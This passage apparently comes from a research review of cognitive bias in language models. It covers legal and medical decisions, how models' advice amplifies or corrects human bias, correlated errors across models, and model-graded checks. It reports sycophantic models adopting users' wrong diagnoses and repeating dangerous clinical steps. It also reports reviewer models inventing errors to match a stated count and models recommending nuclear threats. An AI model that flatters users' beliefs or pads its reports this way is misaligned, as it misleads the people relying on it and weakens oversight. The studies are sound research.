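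GPT-4o corrected a human bias, if the standard is the law as written. Posner and Saran doubt that this makes it a better judge. They argue that experienced judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result, and that GPT-4o's similarity to students suggests it judges less well than professionals do.

Experience may teach judges when a rule produces injustice, but it may also give them habits that nobody corrects. The difference between judges and students doesn't show which of these happened. Finding out would require an independent standard, such as a panel's opinion on whether sympathy should count in this kind of appeal.

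The standard also varies with the legal question. Courts often consider a defendant's character and circumstances when choosing a sentence, and a model that ignored them then would make a legal error. The same facts are irrelevant in an appeal about a point of law. Some judges would agree that they have little room to depart from the law. In Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), a conversation between a bankruptcy judge and a law professor about the experiment, Judge Norton says that if the law compels her to create a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it."

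Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another version told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the model Claude drafted and they edited, reports that none of these prompts worked. Even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. A firm that wanted such a system to use some discretion could not get it to do so just by adding an instruction to the prompt.

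A second experiment had a similar result. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had 61 federal judges decide a fictitious car accident case in which the main question was which state's law applied. They found only weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions. The University of Chicago Law School reports that when Posner and his collaborators gave AI models a choice-of-law case, the models applied the rules consistently and without error, whereas the human judges had reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes.

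A perfect score is possible only when there is a clear right answer, and many legal questions don't have one. Klerman and Spamann's design included both firm rules and looser standards, which leave more to the judge's discretion. Under a loose standard, two judges can disagree without either making an error. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even for tasks such as interpreting a term in a contract or statute.

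Models can give very different advice about contracts when the law leaves a choice. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Rizner and Krzus, 2025) asked models whether to break a contract when doing so would be profitable even after paying damages. One model recommended breaking it in 3.9% of cases and another in 100%. Adding a clause that fixed the damages in advance raised the average rate of recommending a breach by 8.9 percentage points, an effect that resembles one found in people. The choice of model could therefore affect the decision far more than this human-like bias did.

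### What separates amplified from corrected biases

The comparisons with people are few, but they differ in an interesting way:

| Decision | Comparison group | Model's bias compared with people's | Did the prompt state a rule for the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, by wording | Clinicians in earlier research | Generally larger | No |
| Low-margin orders | Participants in an experiment from 2000 | Larger | No |
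| High-margin orders | The same participants | About equal for GPT-4 and GPT-4o | No |
| Options with a default or suggestion | People on the same task | Larger | No |
| Appeal with a sympathetic defendant | Federal judges on the same case | Smaller | Yes, through statute and precedent |

The pattern suggests that a model corrects a bias when it has a rule that determines the answer and can apply it. Without such a rule, the wording and layout of the question have more influence. The stock orders are stronger evidence for this than the comparison between studies, because the same models came much closer to the best order when the prompt included a formula.

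Models don't always follow a rule they know. The newsvendor formula appears in many textbooks, yet Liu and colleagues found that some models calculated the right quantity and then ordered a different one. But GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro allowed for false positives in the viral test, with no significant difference between the versions, perhaps because that rule is familiar. Explaining framing bias to the investment models had little effect, which may be because a warning about bias doesn't provide a rule for finding the answer.

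There are other possible explanations. Training may have taught models to discount emotional appeals such as sympathy but not the influence of a default or a number. The court case and the medical cases also differ in length and in the amount of irrelevant detail. An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only the rule. It would remove the governing precedent from the court case and tell the model in the lung cancer case to choose the treatment with the higher five-year survival rate. If the rule explains the difference, sympathy should start to influence the court decision and wording should stop influencing the treatment decision.

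A rule also prevents only some biases. If an insurer requires two estimates for every claim above €5,000, sympathy for a claimant can't change that requirement, but the order of the estimates may still affect how a model interprets them.

### From written cases to working systems

A written case, or vignette, contains all the facts that matter and usually little else. A deployed system has to find the facts in records, ask for missing ones and use tools. AgentClinic directly tests how much this difference affects accuracy, because its main set of patients comes from the same kind of exam questions that models answer in written form. Accuracy on the written questions only weakly predicted accuracy in the consultations, and some models' accuracy fell to less than a tenth of its level on the written questions.

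Patients built from real hospital records were harder still:

| Model playing the doctor | Patients from exam questions | Patients from hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4 | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 24.0% |

These four models ranked in the same order on both sets, so a simulated consultation may predict which model will do better on real records, but it doesn't predict how well that model will do. The consultations based on real records are also simulated, with another model playing the patient.

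Missing information reduced accuracy more than the biases did. When the researchers cut the number of messages from 20 to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, while a biased patient lowered it by 4 points. A model that resists every misleading sentence in a written case may still fail because it never asks the right question. Bias could also affect which questions it asks. In some consultations, Mixtral concentrated on a recent diagnosis and ignored symptoms the patient mentioned later. A test that supplies all the facts at the start can't detect this.

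Tools can improve decisions or make them worse. A notebook for keeping notes between cases raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B as the doctor by up to 92% in relative terms, while GPT-3.5 did worse with every tool. Notes from earlier patients might also make the model more likely to diagnose the next patient with the last one's disease, a bias that BiasMedQA imitates with a single sentence. The accuracy figures combine any such bias with the benefit of the notes, so they don't show whether it occurred.

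Even an accurate measurement from a vignette has to be combined with the conditions in which the system works. Suppose a model recommends surgery to 75% of patients when it reads survival rates and to 12% when it reads mortality rates, as in Wang and Redelmeier's study. If a share *w* of a hospital's records uses survival rates, the overall share of recommendations for surgery is

0.75w + 0.12(1 − w)

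If half of a hospital's records use each wording, the model recommends surgery in about 44% of cases, and patients with the same disease get different advice depending on who wrote their record. If all the records use survival rates, similar patients get consistent advice, but the hospital operates on 75% of them because of a choice of wording that perhaps nobody considered. A check for inconsistent decisions would detect the effect of wording only in the first case.

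Conditions in an online shop will change because sellers profit from any bias they discover. If an agent favours a certain position or label, sellers will compete for it, and the bias may affect many more purchases than a test with randomly arranged products suggests. Hospital records involve no equivalent to these sellers, although a patient who wants a particular drug may describe their symptoms in a way that supports prescribing it.

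The most direct test of a deployed system is to run a sample of past cases through it twice, changing only an element that should not matter. The operator runs the whole system with its usual records and tools but does not carry out its decisions. For example, an insurer could reverse the order of two repair estimates in 500 old claims and count how many decisions change. Some decisions would change anyway because of randomness, so the insurer also has to rerun the unaltered claims and compare the two counts.

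## Does a model's advice amplify or correct the bias of the person who decides?

A model's advice corrects a person's bias when the advice is right and the person follows it, and amplifies the bias when it repeats an error the person was already inclined to make. People often say what they believe when they ask for advice, and many models then shift their answers towards that belief. In some experiments, people kept making an AI system's errors after its advice had stopped.

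### A patient who insists on a diagnosis

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who arrive with a diagnosis in mind. They turned 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam into three-round conversations in which GPT-4o mini played the patient. A neutral patient described the case fully. A biased patient had settled on one of the wrong answers, stressed the symptoms that fitted it and played down the others without hiding them.

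| Model giving the diagnosis | Accuracy with a neutral patient | Accuracy with a biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% |

With a biased patient, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than random guessing among the four options. When it was wrong, it gave the patient's mistaken diagnosis 81% of the time, whereas random errors would have matched it a third of the time. The model therefore repeated the patient's mistake in about 61% of its consultations, compared with about 16% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

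The patient's bias also affected diagnoses that a second model made from the transcript. When GPT-4o talked to the patient and o1-mini diagnosed from the transcript, accuracy was 85.2% with neutral patients and 72.8% with biased ones. When o1-mini also held the conversation, its accuracy with biased patients was 85.1%. A doctor who relies on a chatbot's notes might be misled in the same way.

Zuo and colleagues describe the simulation as a stress test because few real patients hold to one explanation so firmly. The simulated patients were always wrong, like the colleagues in BiasMedQA, so the models gained nothing by taking their beliefs into account. No people took part, so the study shows how a patient's belief changes the advice, but not whether the advice makes patients more mistaken. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

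### Can a model catch a user's bias?

A user's way of thinking might also affect a model when the user doesn't propose an answer. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested eight models of 2024 for nine biases from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. Each model answered the control and treatment versions with no earlier message, after a neutral message from a user, and after a message that expressed one of the nine biases. If *m* is the size of the bias score without its sign, the total change has two parts:

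m_biased − m_none = (m_neutral − m_none) + (m_biased − m_neutral)

The total change in score is the effect of having any earlier message plus the effect of that message's biased content. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. Having a message therefore raised the score by 0.086 and its biased content lowered it by 0.035, a net rise of 0.051.

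Six of the eight models had bias scores 0.022 to 0.051 higher after a biased message than with no message. GPT-4o's score didn't change, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell by about 0.06. A user showing one bias did not make the model more prone to that bias than to others. Only the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, grew in every model.

Even these small increases are uncertain, because the scores have no sign and an earlier message may simply have made the answers less consistent.

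The simulated patients, who named a specific answer and argued for it, had a much larger effect. A model seems more likely to adopt a user's beliefs than to make the same kind of errors as the user, although the two studies used different tasks.

### When a doctor shares an opinion first

Doctors who ask a model for a second opinion may include their own reasoning in the request. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects models' diagnoses, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model listed possible diagnoses from the case alone, then listed them again after seeing a clinician's notes and being told to do its own analysis.

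Expert notes, which included the correct diagnosis, raised the share of the models' lists that contained it by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain must come from models copying the diagnosis from the notes. Misleading notes, which omitted the correct diagnosis, lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, but by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5's share fell by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

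The misleading notes also recommended unsuitable next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert raters considered potentially fatal, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings. Newer models are therefore less likely to repeat a doctor's mistakes, but they still repeat some dangerous ones.

A doctor who gets her own view back may take it for independent confirmation. Suppose she is 70% sure of one of two diagnoses and asks a model that is right 80% of the time when it judges independently. If the model agrees with her, Bayes' rule raises her confidence to

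0.7 · 0.8 / (0.7 · 0.8 + 0.3 · 0.2) ≈ 90%

Now suppose that she states her view first, and that the model then agrees with her in 90% of the cases where she is right and in 60% of those where she is wrong. Its agreement should raise her confidence only to

0.7 · 0.9 / (0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.6) ≈ 78%

Suppose a doctor is 70% confident in a diagnosis, and a model agrees with her. If the model would have agreed with any diagnosis, its agreement is not evidence, and she should stay at 70%. A doctor who doesn't know how much her own notes influenced the answer will be too confident, even if the model never gives her a new wrong idea.

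### Summaries that change the tone

A model can also influence a decision without recommending anything, by changing the framing of the information it summarizes. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), by Alessa and colleagues, compared the framing of media interviews and product reviews with that of models' summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Llama models changed the framing, for example from neutral to positive or from positive to negative, in 14.5% to 16% of cases. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. These are old models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

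Alessa and colleagues also reportedly asked 70 people whether they would buy a product, and 84% said they would after reading a model's summary, compared with 52% after reading the original review. This fits poorly with the analysis of the texts, which suggests that models tend to tone down praise in product reviews, because that should make people less willing to buy. The choice of reviews or the brevity of the summaries may have mattered as much as the framing.

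If the summaries left out relevant facts, such as a complaint about the battery, the buyers were missing information, so the difference isn't purely a framing effect.

### Right and wrong advice on the same puzzles

An adviser can only amplify an error that people are prone to, so a good test uses questions on which people make a known error. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Next to each puzzle was a chat window with GPT-4o, which participants could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o randomly give either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one, with a short explanation.

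In the first experiment, with 359 people, the chat could correct the human error or make it more common, depending on the answer it was set to give. Participants without the chat solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the intuitive error.

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The 79.8% overstates the chat's influence, because some participants would have made the intuitive error without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

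Access to the chat also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People assigned more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Sun and colleagues had found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in their participants, whose overconfidence more than doubled when they saw a model's answer.

Participants differed widely. Those who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow wrong answers, and those who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

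Shaw and Nave then tested whether people would be more careful if accuracy mattered to them. In an experiment with 450 people, some earned money for right answers and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. It also changed their accuracy:

| | Without the chat | With right advice | With wrong advice |
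|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With payment and feedback, accuracy rose in every column, but it rose most without the chat. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 without payment and feedback. The figures without the chat rest on only one puzzle per person. The experiment also can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. Outside the experiment, few people who take advice on a pension or a diagnosis find out immediately whether it was right.

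Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that the aim is a system "that helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". In these experiments, right advice helped people, but wrong advice harmed them even when they received payment and feedback.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who isn't sure can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether advice affects this choice. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle. The advice came from StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong.

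| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| Repeat with prepared AI answers | 44% | 3% |
| Advice on request, with payment and reminders | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% |

People with access to the model answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, the share of correct answers without payment was 27.5% for people without the model and 9.2% for people with it. In the one experiment that asked people how confident they were, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the model and 76 with it.

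Participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying that they didn't know, so answering made money on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment with reminders, people without AI answered 27% of questions correctly and about 32% incorrectly, and lost about half a cent per question. People with AI answered 16% correctly and about 76% incorrectly, and lost about 6 cents per question.

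Payment made people ask for advice less often. In the same experiment, payment also raised the share of "I don't know" answers, from 2% to 8% among people with access to AI and from 32% to 41% among those without it. Access to AI therefore lowered the share by a similar amount in both cases, 30 percentage points without payment and 33 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the change because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. If an assistant has answered someone's questions well for months, it may be reasonable for them to believe it about a film. The experiments show how harmful that trust is when it is misplaced, but they don't show whether people would answer as quickly if the advice were usually right. Newer models the researchers checked got several of the six questions right, so the average effect of a current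 assistant could be quite different.

### A demanding conversation

The way a chatbot talks can strengthen a bias even if the chatbot gives no advice. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot asked 1,648 people standardised questions and then presented a classic choice problem. Some people first answered simple questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare musicians and remember the details for later, and the chatbot gave the musicians' fees and ratings only relative to one another.

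The people in the complex conversation reported more mental effort, and their choices showed stronger framing and status quo effects in some problems but not all. Earlier research also found that mental load strengthened framing effects. A customer who has just worked through a long exchange about insurance terms may therefore be more likely to keep the existing policy, whatever the chatbot advises.

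Both groups used a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show that people decide worse in a conversation than on a paper form. A chatbot that asks short, clear questions might even reduce the load.

### After the advice stops

The best-known experiments on lasting effects, reported in Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), used a fictitious AI rather than a language model. The researchers had fixed its advice in advance. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells, presented as tissue samples, and decided which colour was more common. The advice was correct for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the ten with one particular mix of colours.

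In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the advice misclassified 2.2 of these ten images on average, and those without it misclassified 0.7. In a second experiment, all 199 participants then judged 25 more images without advice. Those who had previously received advice continued to make the AI's error. They had apparently learned a wrong rule from the advice, although they had learned the right one at the start.

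Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how a bias passes from people to an AI system and back. In their main experiment, 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" for 53%. A convolutional neural network, a program that classifies images, chose it for 65% after being trained on their judgements.

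A new group of people then worked with the network. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. The share of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing the network's rose from 50% at the start to 56% on average during this phase, and to 61% in the last block. When other people took the network's place, the bias didn't grow.

The network amplified the bias because the human judgements were noisy. When labels are hard to predict from the images, a network can improve its score by choosing the more common label more often. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on two artificial sets of labels, each with 53% "more sad". With labels that were otherwise accurate, the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. With random labels, it rose to 50 points, meaning the network labelled every group "more sad".

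A language model learns from far more varied data than the network in the experiment, so it may not amplify errors by the same amount. The experiment also doesn't show how long the change in people's judgements lasts, because it measured those judgements while people were still working with the network. A later experiment in the same study used a popular text-to-image system.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed, apparently unintentionally, after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Such a change is harmful only if the predictions are flawed. Clinicians may learn a better rule from an accurate model, and in Glickman and Sharot's experiments people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate system.

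People may also return to the models most likely to confirm their errors. In 2026, *Science* published an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on models that tend to agree with the user. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that agreeable answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, but increased their trust in the model and their preference for it. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a model's advice has corrected an error.

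### How good must the adviser be?

Shaw and Nave chose at random whether the chat was right, so their average results say little about a real assistant. Their figures can be combined with an assumed accuracy for the model. If the model is right with probability *m*, and people are right in 71.0% of cases after right advice and 31.5% after wrong advice, the accuracy of people with access to it is

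A = 0.710 · m + 0.315 · (1 − m) = 0.315 + 0.395 · m

This assumes that people would use and follow the chat as they did in the first experiment, whatever its accuracy.

| Accuracy of the model alone | People without the model | People with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 43% |
| 45% | 46% | 49% |
| 75% | 46% | 61% |
| 96% | 46% | 69% |

Access to the model helps people when the model is right more than about 36% of the time. ChatGPT with GPT-4 solved 96% of Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles of this kind, so a real assistant should correct human errors on them far more often than it causes them. This is the strongest case here for advice correcting bias, and it concerns puzzles with a computable answer.

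Above an accuracy of about 52%, however, the model alone would do better than people who have access to it. The gap widens as the model improves. At 96% accuracy, the gap is 27 points, largely because people didn't open the chat on almost half of the puzzles, and a better model can't help with those.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, found a similar gap among doctors. GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who could consult it, and access to it did not significantly improve the physicians' scores. The trial measured the quality of diagnostic reasoning on written cases, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 reduced any particular bias. Lopez and colleagues cite similar research on patients, who may be no better at identifying their condition with a model's help even if the model does well alone.

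Patients may also leave out important symptoms, for example by mentioning a headache but not a stiff neck. Advice that is reasonable given the description can then be wrong for the patient.

### When the adviser hears the bias first

For numerical estimates, a simple formula combines the two directions of influence. Let *b* be the person's bias without advice and *b₀* the model's own bias. Let *k* be the share of the person's bias that the model takes over from the request, and *w* the share of the way that the person then moves towards the advice. The person's final bias is

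(1 − w) · b + w · (b₀ + k · b)

Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, so *w* = ⅓ is a cautious assumption. If an irrelevant number has raised someone's estimate by 12 points, advice has these effects:

| Model's own bias (b₀) | Share taken over from the person (k) | Person's final bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
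| 0 | 0.75 | 11 |
| −12 | 0 | 4 |
| 24 | 0 | 16 |

An unbiased model removes a third of the person's error if it isn't given their estimate, but only a twelfth if its advice reflects three quarters of their bias. A model with the opposite bias corrects the person more than an unbiased one would, but the same advice would introduce an error for someone without the human bias. A model that is more biased than the person increases their error. This might happen in moral dilemmas, where Cheung and colleagues found a stronger omission bias in models than in people.

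Greater trust raises *w*, which helps only if the advice is less biased than the person. If the model repeats the person's view, so that *b₀* is 0 and *k* is 1, the final bias equals the original bias for every value of *w*. But the person may now be sure enough of the unchanged estimate to skip a second opinion.

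## What changes when many decisions go to the same few models?

When many institutions rely on the same few models, fewer of their errors cancel out. Different models make many of the same mistakes, so adding more models helps less than one might expect. It is less clear whether this is worse than leaving the decisions to people, who also share biases.

### Shared and scattered errors

Suppose 100 insurers each estimate the damage from a flood in millions of euros, and a government uses the average to set up a relief fund. For the mean of *n* estimates, the expected squared error is

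b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here *b* is the bias that all the insurers share, *σ* is the typical size of the rest of an insurer's error, and *ρ* is the correlation between insurers in that remaining error. With *b* = 5, *σ* = 10 and *n* = 100, the parts are:

| Part | Meaning | If ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b² | Error in the same direction on every flood | 25 | 25 |
| σ²ρ | Error that the insurers make together on one flood, in a direction that varies between floods | 0 | 60 |
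| σ²(1 − ρ)/n | Each insurer's own error, which averaging reduces | 1 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 26 | 85.4 |

Only the insurers' own errors shrink as their number grows. With a million insurers, the totals would still be about 25 and 85.

A small bias shared by all insurers can therefore add more error to an average than larger biases that differ between insurers. Suppose each insurer instead has its own bias, typically of 20, and these biases are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. With *ρ* = 0, a single estimate then has an expected squared error of 20² + 10² = 500, four times the 125 for an insurer with the shared bias of 5. But the average of 100 such estimates has an expected squared error of only 5, compared with 26 when the bias is shared.

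This advantage exists only where the combined result of many decisions matters, as in a relief fund or total lending. A customer of one insurer deals only with that insurer's estimate, so the scattered bias is worse for that customer.

The formula also shows how many independent estimates a correlated group is worth. Apart from the shared bias, 100 estimates with a correlation of 0.6 are as good as

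n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 100 / (1 + 99 · 0.6) ≈ 1.7

independent ones. People's errors are correlated as well, since anchors and wording push most people the same way. Replacing them with models makes the average worse only if the models' errors, taken together, are larger by this formula.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

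These are rates of agreement, so they can't replace *ρ* in the formula. A test in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions gives a closer measure. The researchers also rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the researchers' ratings, because each mistake shifts every model's error by the same amount.

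Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but models from different companies also shared errors. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where known, architecture. If that continues, models will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but they will have a larger share of their remaining mistakes in common.

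*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) makes a rare comparison between panels of models and panels of people. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had judged each pair of sentences, and their most common answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. By a similar calculation, panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on this and two related tasks.

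People's errors were therefore also correlated, but less than the models' were. The comparison favours people because it treats the majority human answer as correct. If all nine models read a sentence in a defensible way that most people don't, their reading counts as a shared error.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02%. Some of the shared errors were also in the same direction. On the questions that every model got wrong, about half of the wrong answers claimed a contradiction that most people did not see. This tendency is part of *b* in the formula, and a vote among the nine models can't remove it.

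### When every employer uses the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can lower the quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator (H) or a shared algorithm (A), which produces the same ranking for both firms if both use it. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Let *U*_A and *U*_H be the average value of the first hire under each method. For the second hire, *U*_AH is the average value if the first firm used the algorithm and the second used its own evaluator, and the other combinations follow the same notation.

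Now suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it doesn't mind which method it uses itself:

U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH

The left side is also the total value of both hires when both firms use the algorithm. A firm that chooses second does better if its rival used the less accurate method, because the rival is then more likely to have left the best candidate. So *U*_AH is smaller than *U*_HH, and

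U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH < U_H + U_HH

The right side is the total when both firms use their own evaluators. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than those evaluators, both firms will prefer it, although together they would hire better people without it. This is because a second firm using the same list repeats its mistakes, whereas its own evaluators would assess the remaining candidates independently.

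The proof shows that this loss is possible, not that it is common or large. Both firms would gain if the algorithm were nearly perfect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture.

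Kim and colleagues tested such predictions in a simulated job market, using real résumés and real model ratings. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter. Some of these exclusions may be correct because the applicants were unsuitable.

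The results were more mixed when each firm had one job to fill. Among the markets that used models, the best applicants were least likely to find a job when all firms used the same model. But applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they wanted in that case, because the few applicants the model favoured could choose among many offers. Firms did best when they used recent models from different companies, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed their stronger correlation.

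### Biases that appear only in groups

A group of models can also develop a bias that its members lack. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two copies each chose a letter, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

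The groups settled on a shared letter without being told to. With only two letters to choose from, agents without memory showed no significant preference, but the groups reliably favoured one of the letters.

The preference came from how agents reacted to their experience. In one test with the letters M and Q, after a particular sequence of letters in which they had failed to match twice, agents chose M next in 85% of cases. After the same sequence with M and Q swapped, they chose Q in only 45%. An unbiased agent would have chosen M in the first case as often as Q in the second.

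The experiment shows a limit of the tests described so far, nearly all of which examine one model at a time. Agents that negotiate prices or pass cases to one another might develop a preference that such a test would miss. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and no letter was better than another, so the experiment doesn't show that groups of models amplify anchoring or framing.

### Models that check other models

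Institutions that can't review every decision may ask a second model to check the first. The check is useful only if the second model catches errors the first one makes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judge which of two answers is better. On the same 400 pairs of answers, the results were:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
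|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six leading and five small models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three leading models come from different companies but had the most strongly correlated errors. If two judges are each wrong in 8% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second will catch only about 40% of the first judge's errors. An independent judge of the same accuracy would catch 92%.

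The same panel also had the most accurate majority. A mixed panel provided more independent information, but its weaker members made more mistakes, so choosing models for their independence can make the majority less accurate. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause of the correlation. Further preference training did not increase it in three of the small models, which suggests that this kind of training alone is not responsible.

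Ignoring the correlation makes weak evidence look strong. When ten judges compare two sets of answers to 100 questions, they cast 1,000 votes. In one category of questions, treating the votes as independent made the difference between the two sets statistically significant in 79% of samples. Counting each question once reduced this to 52%.

A model that grades another model by comparing answers will also mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. In Kohli's study, all nine judges tended to prefer whichever of two answers was labelled A, even when told to avoid such biases. A tenth judge with the same preference would only make a wrong result look more certain.

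The first model can also influence the reviewer directly. In Yang's experiment, raising the error count stated in the prompt by four led GPT and Claude models to report 3.3 to 3.7 more grammatical errors, but Gemini models to report only about 0.2 more.

Part of the change came from invented errors. GPT-4o listed one error in a passage when given no number and six when told there were six. Five of the six were not real errors, and it still missed three real ones. In another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors when given no number and two when told there were two.

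Whether this is anchoring or obedience makes little difference to someone who relies on the check. If the first model reports three problems in a contract and passes that number to a reviewer, the reviewer confirms very little by also reporting three. Yang tested only grammar, so the size of the effect in legal or medical reviews is unknown.

### Advice in a crisis

Shared biases would be most dangerous in decisions about war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine states with nuclear weapons have said people will remain in control of their use. But models may still write the assessments and options that those people use to decide.

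Jensen and colleagues gave eight models many variants of 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists, running each five times. In crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these answers recommended only threatening to use them.

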